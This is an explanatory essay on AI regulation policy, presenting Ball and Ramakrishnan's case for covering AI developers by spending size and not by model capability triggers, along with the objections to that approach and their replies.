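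Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument against capability triggers is that one of regulation's chief tasks, for now, is to help the public and the government find out which properties of AI models are dangerous and how to measure them. If a law applies only once somebody has shown that a model is dangerous, it gives officials no power to investigate before then. They also argue that capability triggers give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing what their models can do.

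Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who intends to sabotage its security. It might also own one model that works well as an autonomous agent but cannot provide dangerous information about biology, and a weaker one that can. Each model might fall below the thresholds on its own, but together they could pose a serious risk.

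Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading AI companies and their spending to change much more slowly than their models.

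One reply is that any test of company size misses small firms with specialized biology models and groups that adapt published ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in sparing small firms and concentrating scarce regulatory staff on the largest ones, but they do not claim that developer-based regulation should be the only kind.

The spending test also requires some interpretation. The sample clause counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with abilities comparable to ordinary human thinking. Accountants could disagree about which projects qualify, and a company might move work to a partner to stay below $1 billion. But most disagreements would be about companies near the threshold, and no one doubts that the largest developers spend far more than $1 billion.

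A more basic reply is that a developer-based law determines only which developers it covers. A covered company still needs to know which models to restrict, and its regulator needs a way to judge whether the company chose well. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may still concern models' properties. Somebody would therefore still have to decide whether a model's help was "significant", but the developer would already have a legal duty to run the tests.
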